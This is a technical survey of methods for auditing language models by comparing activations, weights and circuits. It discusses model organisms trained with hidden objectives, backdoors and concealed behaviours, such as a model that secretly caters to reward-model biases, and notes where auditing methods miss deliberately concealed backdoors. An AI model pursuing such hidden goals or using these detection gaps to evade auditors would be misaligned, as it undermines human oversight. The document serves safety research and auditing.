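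Many of the BatchTopK features would be useful to an auditor. One was strongly active (57) when a user asked Gemma "When were you scared?" but much less active (16) for "When are people scared?" Others responded to false statements by the user or to different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that structure a conversation, which is another reason to examine features at those markers.

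Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about chat behaviour as the part it captured. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious among the chat-only features has therefore searched only part of the difference between the two models.

It also cannot distinguish a concept the model learned during fine-tuning from an old concept it now uses in new situations. Both count as acquired characteristics if they change behaviour, but only a newly learned concept would justify saying that the base model lacked it.

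Even with a good training method, the size of the dictionary can create apparent differences between the models. Features that crosscoders assign to one model tend to be active more often than shared ones, but this gap may not come from fine-tuning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports an artificial test with known concepts in which the gap appeared when a dictionary of 1,024 features had to cover 700 concepts, and disappeared with 4,096 features for 450 concepts.

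Stage-wise fine-tuning of an SAE is another way to attribute features to the model's fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes starting with an SAE for the base model and adapting it in steps, changing the data and the model separately. Researchers can then tell whether a feature shifted because of the new text or the change in the model. The method requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

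### Delta-Crosscoder

Turning a text predictor into an assistant changes the model a great deal, but the trait an auditor is looking for may change it very little. An ordinary crosscoder is then unlikely to represent the trait, because omitting it adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error, and the crosscoder's limited number of features goes to common ones that both models share.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards predicting the difference between the two activations:

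Loss_Δ = ‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σⱼ fⱼ (dⱼ,ft − dⱼ,base)‖²

Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model, and the sum excludes the 20% of features reserved for shared concepts. The remaining 80% must account for the difference, under a tighter limit on how many can be active. The training text includes answers that each model wrote to ordinary prompts. Both models process these answers, because the effects of fine-tuning are most likely to appear there.

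The Delta-Crosscoder paper tests its method on ten model organisms with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. The method succeeded on a model if, for at least one of the top features, the passages that activated it most strongly matched the trait trained into the model, and strengthening or suppressing the feature changed the model's behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. An earlier crosscoder with reserved shared features succeeded on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four, although the paper's list for one of the plain versions has five.

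One model organism was trained on false facts about baking, and its top feature concerned cakes and oven temperatures. Strengthening this feature in the original model made it agree that professional bakers recommend preheating to 450°F. So the original model could already use a direction that the crosscoder had marked as specific to the fine-tuned model.

A method built to find small differences might also report differences that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues checked for this by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Their formula gives a perfectly shared feature a score of 0.5, and every feature not reserved as shared scored between 0.492 and 0.506. The result is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models produce identical activations. Comparing a model with a harmless fine-tune of it would have been a harder test, because the fine-tuning would change the activations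 without planting anything for an auditor to find.

### Comparing unrelated models

Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted the crosscoder to models with different architectures. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. A feature reserved for A cannot help reconstruct B's activations, so training does not push it to become shared.

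They first tested it on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The new design found more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small to cover every concept. It usually also produced more false positives, which they consider a good trade-off for safety work because an auditor can discard false positives later but cannot recover a feature the method missed.

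The researchers then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model. They found a feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. The Qwen feature appeared in all three training runs, which had different random starting points, while the Llama feature appeared in only two. In a comparison of two other models, they unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

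Most of the features reserved for one model did not match any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for initial screening. The method also performed poorly in preliminary tests comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions. An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning should probably use a different method.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, had more trouble comparing unrelated models. They trained two small models from scratch on the same data, one of them a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had almost nothing in common. The researchers concluded that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. This does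 not quite follow, because two separately trained models can represent the same concept in unrelated directions. Testing whether a feature has the same effect in both models is more informative. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this by translating each feature's direction into the other model with a separately trained linear map and steering both models.

### A panel of reference models

A crosscoder has to be retrained, and its features relabelled, for every new pair of models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one dictionary on a panel of several models and reuse it. For a panel of k models, the shared encoder E computes one code z, and each model has its own decoder Dᵢ:

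z = E(h₁, …, h_k), ĥᵢ = Dᵢ z

To add a new model, the auditor leaves the atlas as it is and fits one new decoder, D★. Whatever the atlas cannot rebuild is the residual:

r = h★ − D★ z

A separate SAE trained on the residual then gives a list of features that the panel does not account for, so the panel in effect serves as the reference model.

Wu and Che used five assistant models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built one atlas without Mistral and one without Qwen, so that the excluded model could serve as the new one. They planted three objectives in both models: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, advocating the ancient theory of planetary epicycles, and promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster. A residual feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs they report, three for each model. On Mistral, where they also tried the older methods, the best relevant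 feature ranked 12th with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder.

These rankings came from comparing conversations that elicited the objective with harmless ones, and the residual SAEs were also trained on such conversations. The result shows that an auditor who has prompts that trigger a behaviour can use the atlas to locate the mechanism behind it, though finding those prompts may be harder.

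A finding from an atlas also depends on which models are on the panel. The atlas built without Qwen reconstructed Qwen's activations poorly, and the residual contained a group of features for emergency powers, media suspensions and law-and-order arguments. Wu and Che point out that the atlas might have captured these features if the panel had included models more closely related to Qwen. Conversely, an undesirable behavior shared by every model on the panel would not stand out as unusual.

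### Reading the average difference

A much simpler method does not need a dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 pieces of random web text and subtract one model's activations from the other's. They do this at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens, then average over all the texts:

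δ̄ⱼ = average of (h_ft,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ)

The texts are unrelated, so effects tied to any one subject should largely average out. The remaining difference is a constant shift that fine-tuning produces in the model regardless of the text. The researchers call their tools for interpreting this difference the Activation Difference Lens.

One of these tools is the logit lens. A model's last step turns its final activation into scores for possible next tokens. The logit lens applies that step to an activation from the middle of the network, and an auditor then reads off the tokens with the highest scores.

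Patchscope uses the model itself to decode the activation difference. The auditor writes a prompt that lists several tokens, each in the form "token → token", and ends with a question mark. The auditor then replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the difference, and the model predicts the token that the difference most resembles. For a model trained to love cats, the candidates included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

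The third tool is steering, which adds the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate the effect of fine-tuning. When the researchers did this to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started recommending high-growth stocks.

The logit lens assumes that the middle of the network represents a concept in the same direction as the end, which is often wrong. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, it measures how a small change to an activation h at layer ℓ affects the final-layer activations at that token and later ones, averaged over ordinary text:

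J_ℓ = average of Σ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, summed over positions t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ before reading it carries it forward to the last layer. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary logit lens. When Petrowitsch and colleagues applied the method to activation differences, it raised the rank of the relevant word for backdoors with a fixed reply or a particular topic, but not for one that made the model comply with harmful requests.

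### The test on 33 model organisms

*Narrow Finetuning* tests activation differences on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents. Six had been trained on harmful advice and become misaligned more broadly, six had been trained to play a game in which they had to hint at a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

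GPT-5 agents were asked to work out what each model had been fine-tuned on. Some agents received the Patchscope and logit lens results and steered answers to 20 prompts, while black-box agents received only ordinary answers to the same prompts. Agents could also send a limited number of further prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. Another language model, which had the correct answers, graded their conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

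| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agents given activation differences did far better than the black-box agents, even when they could not ask the model any questions. The black-box agents did do well on the secret-word models, whose responses openly mentioned that they were playing a game.

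The advantage remained when the researchers used the original pretrained model as the reference, which they tested with five sets of false facts on two models. The agent's grades did not change significantly, even though the difference from the reference now included everything the model had learned in becoming an assistant.

That robustness also suggests that the planted traits were unusually easy to see. Every training document in a set was about the same subject, so a model could improve its predictions by always favouring that subject. The researchers tested this explanation by taking the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference between the two models' activations and replacing it with the original model's component. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, as one would expect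 if the models had overfitted.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed much of the signal. Adding only 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 training documents reduced it considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In one model, Llama 3.2 1B, mixing also weakened the false beliefs themselves, which may explain part of the drop there. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. The 91% therefore applies to narrow fine-tuning, and an auditor should expect less from a model with a normal, varied training history.

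Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with the best published scores for activation differences. The two methods scored about equally on false facts and harmful advice, and both got perfect scores on the secret word. Activation differences did better on the love of cats. The comparison is rough, because one method's scores came from an agent that could question the model and the other's came from a grader looking at fixed examples.

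### Comparing the weights

An auditor who has both models' weights can compare them without running any text. Subtracting one weight matrix from the other gives a table of millions of small changes. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites that table as a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

W_ft − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part describes one change to the layer. When the input points in direction v, the layer now adds more of direction u to its output, and σ gives the size of the effect. If fine-tuning taught the model one narrow thing, the first few parts may account for most of the change.

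Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded the leading output directions into tokens with a refined version of the Jacobian lens, which filters out noisy estimates. They tested the method on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten tokens included a word naming the hidden behaviour. For ordinary backdoors, comparing the two models' output probabilities worked just as well.

The 12 settings included backdoors trained to leave as little trace as possible on normal text. Comparing activations and outputs mostly failed to detect these backdoors, but comparing weights still worked. Other changes to the model hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other methods. No single method worked in both cases, so an auditor who suspects deliberate concealment should use more than one.

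*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses SVD to keep only the largest part of each weight difference in the 56 AuditBench models, to isolate the planted behaviour from the rest of the fine-tuning. The method did much better than earlier methods on models trained on synthetic documents, but barely beat the baseline on models that had learned the same behaviours from example conversations (transcript distillation). The way a model was trained can therefore determine whether a weight comparison finds anything, even when the behaviour and the original model are the same.

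### How much the outputs already reveal

Some of the strongest alternatives to interpretability methods don't look inside the model. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) compares the scores that the model gives to every possible next token in ordinary text before and after fine-tuning. At each position it notes the tokens whose scores rose most, then counts which tokens come up most often. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes may give "cake" a higher score in unrelated text, even if it would never write the word there.

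Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than comparing activations did at every mixture of narrow and unrelated training data, and agents given its results also got better grades. On models with many planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. The method can also pick up incidental features of the training data. For a model trained on invented documents about baking and computer code, one group of tokens consisted almost entirely of words in capitals, because the documents had capitalised headings. The method requires scores for the whole vocabulary, which an auditor can't get by reading a model's answers.

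Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared models using only their responses. They gave two models the same 1,000 real user prompts and had a language model describe how each pair of responses differed. They then grouped similar descriptions, summarised each group as a hypothesis, and tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. This method did about as well as one based on SAE features, and its hypotheses were usually more general. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its hypotheses was that the newer version used more tables, while the SAE method's was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters.

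The SAE in this comparison belonged to a separate model that read the answers of the models under study, so both methods worked from the same text. The result is a good reason to try the simple approach first, but it does not show that comparing answers works as well as comparing activations or training a crosscoder. *Narrow Finetuning* comes closer to testing that, and there the black-box agents did much worse. Agents can also automate the comparison of outputs. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes one that looks for behavioural differences between two models and checks them.

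Kempf and colleagues also tested the model that secretly assumes its user is a woman. Neither of their methods found the assumption. They did find that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers, but this was only a side effect of its training. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model an opportunity to reveal the assumption, and it rarely did so even on those. Better prompts might have helped. But Cywiński and colleagues had already found the assumption in the activations of such a model, so comparing the two models' internals could plausibly have revealed it even though the answers did not.

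## Tracing the circuit behind an answer

A circuit adds causal links to a list of active features, showing which of them affected the answer. The list alone doesn't show this, even when narrowed to features that changed in fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues used circuits to tell a real calculation from an attempt to agree with the user. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't compute this cosine directly, but it wrote that the value was about 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the user's answer.

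The features that led to the "8" included ones for the user's 4 and for dividing by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the answer it was meant to check. The researchers also asked for 5 × √0.64, with the same claimed answer. The written steps looked similar and the model wrote the same digit, but this time the features behind it were for taking the square root of 64. When the researchers varied the claimed answer, the model changed its cosine to match every time but kept getting the square root right.

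### Building an attribution graph

The researchers found these circuits with attribution graphs, which diagram estimated causal links between features for one prompt and one token of the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

The main obstacle is the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP's output is not proportional to its input, so the effect of one feature passing through it depends on all the others. An SAE is little help here, because it describes an activation at one point and not what the next MLP does with it. A transcoder instead takes the MLP's input and predicts its output, using a long list of features of which only a few are active. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

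a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, E_ℓ holds the encoder weights, and a_ℓ is the list of feature strengths. JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero. D_{k→ℓ} holds the directions that features from layer k add at layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. As with an SAE, training penalizes both prediction errors and having many active features.

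Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter graphs because each feature can write to many layers. On a prompt about the capitals of Croatia and Denmark, ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer. However, the original model may have gone through those seven steps, in which case the shorter graph represents its computation less literally.

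Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding the easiest cases. That is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add an error node, which is the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze attention (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the factors that rescale activations between layers, using the values from the original model. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

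With those parts frozen, the direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

The weight w_{s→t} measures how much of what s writes reaches the encoder of t, added up over every direct route through the residual stream and the frozen attention. All the effects on t add up to its score before the threshold. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "chocolate" has these inputs (the numbers are invented):

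| Source | Strength | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe feature | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Reward-model feature | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Soup feature | 4.0 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Error node | | | 0.5 |

The total is 1.6. The soup feature is the most active, so a ranking by activation would have put it first, even though it makes "chocolate" less likely.

A full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the effects and scale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. In the example the sizes sum to 2.4, and the recipe feature's share is 1.2/2.4 = 0.5. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the answer is the sum over all paths leading there. If A is the table of shares, this sum is:

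A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Removing the least influential nodes typically leaves a tenth of the original nodes, which explain 20% less of the behaviour than the full set. The influence calculation ignores signs, so a feature can look influential even when its positive and negative effects cancel out.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group features that play the same role into supernodes. When they asked the 18-layer model to complete an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered here, so they treated the three features as one. They grouped the features by hand because no automated method they tried was good enough.

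The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to change features in the original model and check whether the effects match. Suppressing the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for writing "DA", as the graph predicted. More generally, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Predictions are good for the next few layers but much worse many layers later. The tests also freeze attention, so they can't reveal effects that depend on changes in attention.

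### What the graph leaves out

An error node affects later features, but it has no inputs of its own and no interpretable meaning, so tracing stops there. The largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder, which had 30 million features, had a reconstruction error of about 22%, and the error can be far higher on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, and refusal features were active at the assistant marker, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. An auditor would have the same problem with a backdoor that has a strange trigger, because a transcoder is unlikely to have features for such text.

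Freezing attention also hides why the model attended to particular parts of the prompt. When Claude answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the "B" in the question. It did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct, because the model did that by attending to option B. Similarly, the graph in the cosine example shows that the model used the user's claimed answer, but not why it attended to that answer, which is what an auditor looking for sycophancy would most like to know.

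Graphs also show only active features by default, although an inactive feature can matter just as much. In conversations, Claude's features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues discovered this by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin. To learn why a model did not admit to something, an auditor would probably need to compare a similar pair of prompts.

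### Cheaper ways to score what mattered

Training a cross-layer transcoder is expensive. Some methods skip it and score the model's existing parts, such as attention heads, MLPs or single neurons. The standard for these scores is activation patching. The auditor runs the model on an original prompt and on a similar patch prompt with a different answer, copies the activation of one part n from the second run into the first, and measures the change in a score L:

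c(n) = L(original run with n patched) − L(original run)

For the soup question below, L could be how much higher the model scores "chocolate" than "vegetables". Each part needs its own run, and a model with 4 billion parameters can have about 350,000 MLP neurons.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which is the rate at which L changes as each activation changes slightly:

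ĉ(n) = (n_patch − n_original) · ∂L/∂n

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many parts the model has. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply it to the links between parts and prune the least important links.

The estimate can fail badly when L does not change at a steady rate. Suppose L rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the original value is 3 and the patched value is 0, the true effect is −1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is 0. Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient over the path from 3 to 0. The average is 1/3, so the estimate becomes −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is correct. This method requires more passes through the model.

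Relevance patching, or RelP, gets there in a single backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ from an older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation:

ĉ_RelP(n) = (n_patch − n_original) · ρ

The technique starts from L and passes it backwards, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it. Its rules keep the total roughly constant, so contributions don't vanish or get counted twice. In the example, RelP replaces the zero gradient with the ratio of output to input, which is 1/3. RelP also treats attention weights as constants, much as an attribution graph does, so it misses effects that depend on changes in attention.

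Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives another an object and the model has to name the recipient. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, scores from attribution patching had almost no correlation with those from activation patching (0.006), while RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.956. RelP did better than attribution patching on all eight models, but the comparison covered only this one simple task, and auditors don't usually have such closely matched pairs of prompts.

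### The circuit of the model that pleases reward models

Lindsey and colleagues applied attribution graphs to the original version of the model that secretly does what it believes reward models rate highly. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using ordinary pretraining text and the invented documents about reward-model biases, but no conversations.

One feature represented the biases described in the fictional Oxford study. In ordinary text, it was active almost only where the study or its biases came up. The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and statements in the "Human" and "Assistant" format, ending at the assistant marker. The feature was active in all 100. Without the format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. One of the biases is about poems. Five related features were active in 19%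 to 100% of the formatted prompts and at most 3% of the unformatted ones.

The transcoder's training data contained no conversations, so it could not have learned to associate the feature with them. But a transcoder can activate features wrongly on unfamiliar text, so the high counts don't prove that the model uses the feature. To test whether it does, the researchers traced three of the model's odd behaviors.

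The first was adding a rhyme about the poem after writing a requested poem. The model did this about 85% of the time, although training had never rewarded it. In the graph for the word "And", which opens the extra rhyme, features for the conversation format and for AI activated the reward-model features. The reward-model features and poetry features together activated features for adding a closing note. Strongly suppressing the reward-model features lowered the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

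In the second example, a user asked for a list of top law schools. In 42% of 50 samples, the model followed the list by telling users to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime, and in 56% it encouraged them to vote. The same reward-model features were involved, together with features for law. Suppressing them reduced the two rates to 6% and 0%. A list of active features would have shown much the same reward-model features for both prompts, but the graphs show how the subject of the conversation determines which habit those features produce.

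In the third example, the researchers asked the model to name, in one word, the best ingredient to put in a soup, and it replied "Chocolate". The reward-model features had only a weak effect on this answer. Most of the support came from features for things like herbs and aromatics, which are active in recipes generally and had acquired a direct link to "chocolate". Training had explicitly rewarded this habit, unlike the extra rhyme and the advice to call 9-1-1, and it appears to have built a shortcut that no longer depends on the goal. Even so, suppressing the reward-model features changed the answer to "vegetables".

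An auditor might start from a hummus recipe in which the model included chocolate. The graph for that ingredient could lead mainly to cooking features, so the auditor might dismiss the chocolate as a harmless quirk. Habits that training never rewarded revealed the model's goal more clearly, but an auditor who hasn't seen the training data can't tell which habits those are.

Lindsey and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had tied the idea of reward-model biases to the assistant character, so that the model represents it in every conversation. They suggest that auditors look for features bound to the conversation format, since these may reveal a model's most deeply ingrained characteristics. The search is easy to run and doesn't require guessing the trait in advance. But it would also return many harmless features, such as those for being polite or for being an AI, which the auditor would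 have to separate from the concerning ones. Running the same 100 prompts through a version of the model saved before it learned to act on the biases would help with this and directly test when the link formed.

### What the researchers knew beforehand

The researchers knew before they started that the model had a hidden goal, which documents had taught it, and which biases it had learned. They could therefore choose prompts about poems, law and recipes that they knew would bring out the behaviour. They had also trained their transcoder on the invented documents, which made it more likely to develop a feature for the Oxford study. Someone without those documents might have had no such feature to find. This prior knowledge is less of a concern for the suppression tests, because the researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects.

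The case therefore shows that the method can explain a known trait, but it is weaker evidence that the method can discover an unknown one. When Anthropic published the Llama replication of this model, the researchers who built the replication reported a related feature. They were unsure whether finding it would have helped a team of auditors, because they had not run an auditing game.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among those successes. They write that the method has a very significant likelihood of missing an important computation, so finding nothing wrong should only slightly reduce suspicion of a model.

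The work is also slow. Understanding a graph can take over an hour, and each graph explains only one token. In a long answer, it is often unclear which token to trace. The researchers had not applied the method to prompts longer than about 100 tokens. Results from one prompt are also hard to extend to others, partly because transcoders split concepts into narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

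Outside auditors can now do some of this work themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for building the graphs on open-weight models, and Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. The library needs a model that already has transcoders. As with SAEs, transcoders made for the original model may fit the fine-tuned one poorly, which would enlarge the error nodes.

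### How much depends on the method

Two auditors can also trace the same behaviour in the same model and get different circuits if they use different methods. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared RelP with a method based on integrated gradients on six tasks and five models. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of parts they share, divided by the number of parts in either. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. The integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

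These circuits mattered to the model, but they were not specific to their tasks. With integrated gradients, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, but they changed from one example to the next. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4% of an example's circuit.

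An auditor who removes a circuit and sees a trait disappear should check whether unrelated abilities disappeared with it. Attribution graphs use features rather than heads or neurons, which might help, but Li and Subramani found preliminary evidence that feature circuits have similar problems.

Comparing the circuits of two models, for example before and after fine-tuning, adds more choices. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small models to predict the next step in simple logical proofs. They generated the proofs from fixed rules, so a difference between circuits could not come from a change in the task. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero.

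When Sheng and Fu compared two models' circuits by groups of connections, they found little overlap, sometimes hardly more than chance, but the circuits' ten top-scoring attention heads looked very similar. Much of that similarity came from ties. Many heads had equal scores, and a fixed tie-breaking rule can pick the same heads in both models even if neither model relies on them. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap between the top heads fell sharply.

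Some results were less fragile. Proofs that combine several rules used some parts that single-rule proofs did not. Removing these parts from one of the models reduced its accuracy on the combined proofs and left its accuracy on single-rule proofs mostly unchanged. This is more convincing evidence than an overlap score because the removal tests a prediction about behaviour that could have failed. Sheng and Fu recommend that any claim about a circuit specify which circuit was extracted, how it was extracted and how it was compared with others. The models in this experiment were small and specialised, but the tie problem is not specific to them.

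### What interventions can establish

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask which claims about a mechanism a finite number of experiments can settle. Their answer depends on a quantity D*, the amount of information that one trial gives, on average, for telling the real mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, with α as the accepted risk of error, a method that is sure to confirm a true claim needs on average at least

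log(1/α) / D*

trials. With a 5% risk and D* = 0.01, for instance, that is about 300.

Behaviour alone can leave D* at zero. Two small networks built by He and colleagues, one with feedback loops and one without, gave identical outputs for every input at the moment of testing, so no input-output test at that moment could tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. This is a strong argument for access to internals when studying how a model works, but a weaker one when judging whether it is safe, because a dangerous trait would have to change the outputs on some prompt.

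Trained networks can also perform a task about equally well with different circuits. When naming a recipient, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer, while five other models with the same architecture needed only two. All six were about 99% accurate.

He and colleagues then registered claims about seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, along with how much testing they expected each claim to need, and tested them. They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and 89% of those needed about as much testing as predicted. A typical claim was that some set of at most k heads carries a certain piece of information, meaning that copying those heads' activations from another prompt changes the answer accordingly at a rate above a chosen threshold. Claims with rates close to the threshold need more testing, and halving the distance to it roughly quadruples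 the amount.

These claims could be tested only because someone had first proposed them and stated them this precisely. A certificate that two heads carry a fact does not rule out that other parts of the model do something nobody thought to test. In the law-school example, the narrow claim that suppressing the reward-model features brings mentions of 9-1-1 below 20% is easy to support. The researchers saw mentions in 3 of 50 samples, and if the true rate were 20%, 3 or fewer would occur about 0.6% of the time. The claim that the model has the goal of pleasing reward models is much harder to state in a form that an intervention could prove false.

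## Translating activations into sentences

Auditors often can't tell from a list of features which claims to test, because a feature dictionary can describe an activation only in terms of the concepts in the dictionary. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE on general text and used it to audit the model that writes what reward models rate highly, they found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the biases of reward models, which are why the model adds chocolate.

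Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs as complex objects that trained researchers must interpret. Auditors have therefore begun to use language models that describe activations in ordinary sentences. Anyone can read these sentences, and they can express combinations of concepts that a fixed list of features may not include, but they can also be plausible and false.

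### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input, together with a question about them, and writes an answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study and fine-tune it on about a million examples with known answers. There are three kinds:

- Questions about instructions. The researchers tell the studied model to act like a pirate, for instance, record its activations during a conversation, and train the oracle to describe how the assistant behaves.
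- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded ones. This requires no labels, so any text can supply examples.

The oracle's prompt contains one placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

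h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Because of the scaling, the oracle can accept activations from different layers, and even the difference between two models' activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on "Taboo" models, which Cywiński and colleagues had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The auditor records the model's activations on a prompt and asks the oracle for the secret word. The oracle's training had included no activations from fine-tuned models, but it was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On another model, which secretly follows encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier white-box methods, but did worse than black-box prompting.

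An auditor who asks for the secret word assumes there is one, but auditors usually don't know what to ask. Karvonen and colleagues also tried a general question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", on models trained to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. They gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. The results were about as good as those of the Activation Difference Lens, and were typically enough to identify the subject of the training.

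### Where an oracle's answer comes from

A correct answer does not prove that the oracle found it in the model's reasoning. The oracle may recover the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested for it with pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary measurement. They selected 54 fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in the answer to either version. The words were the same, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases.

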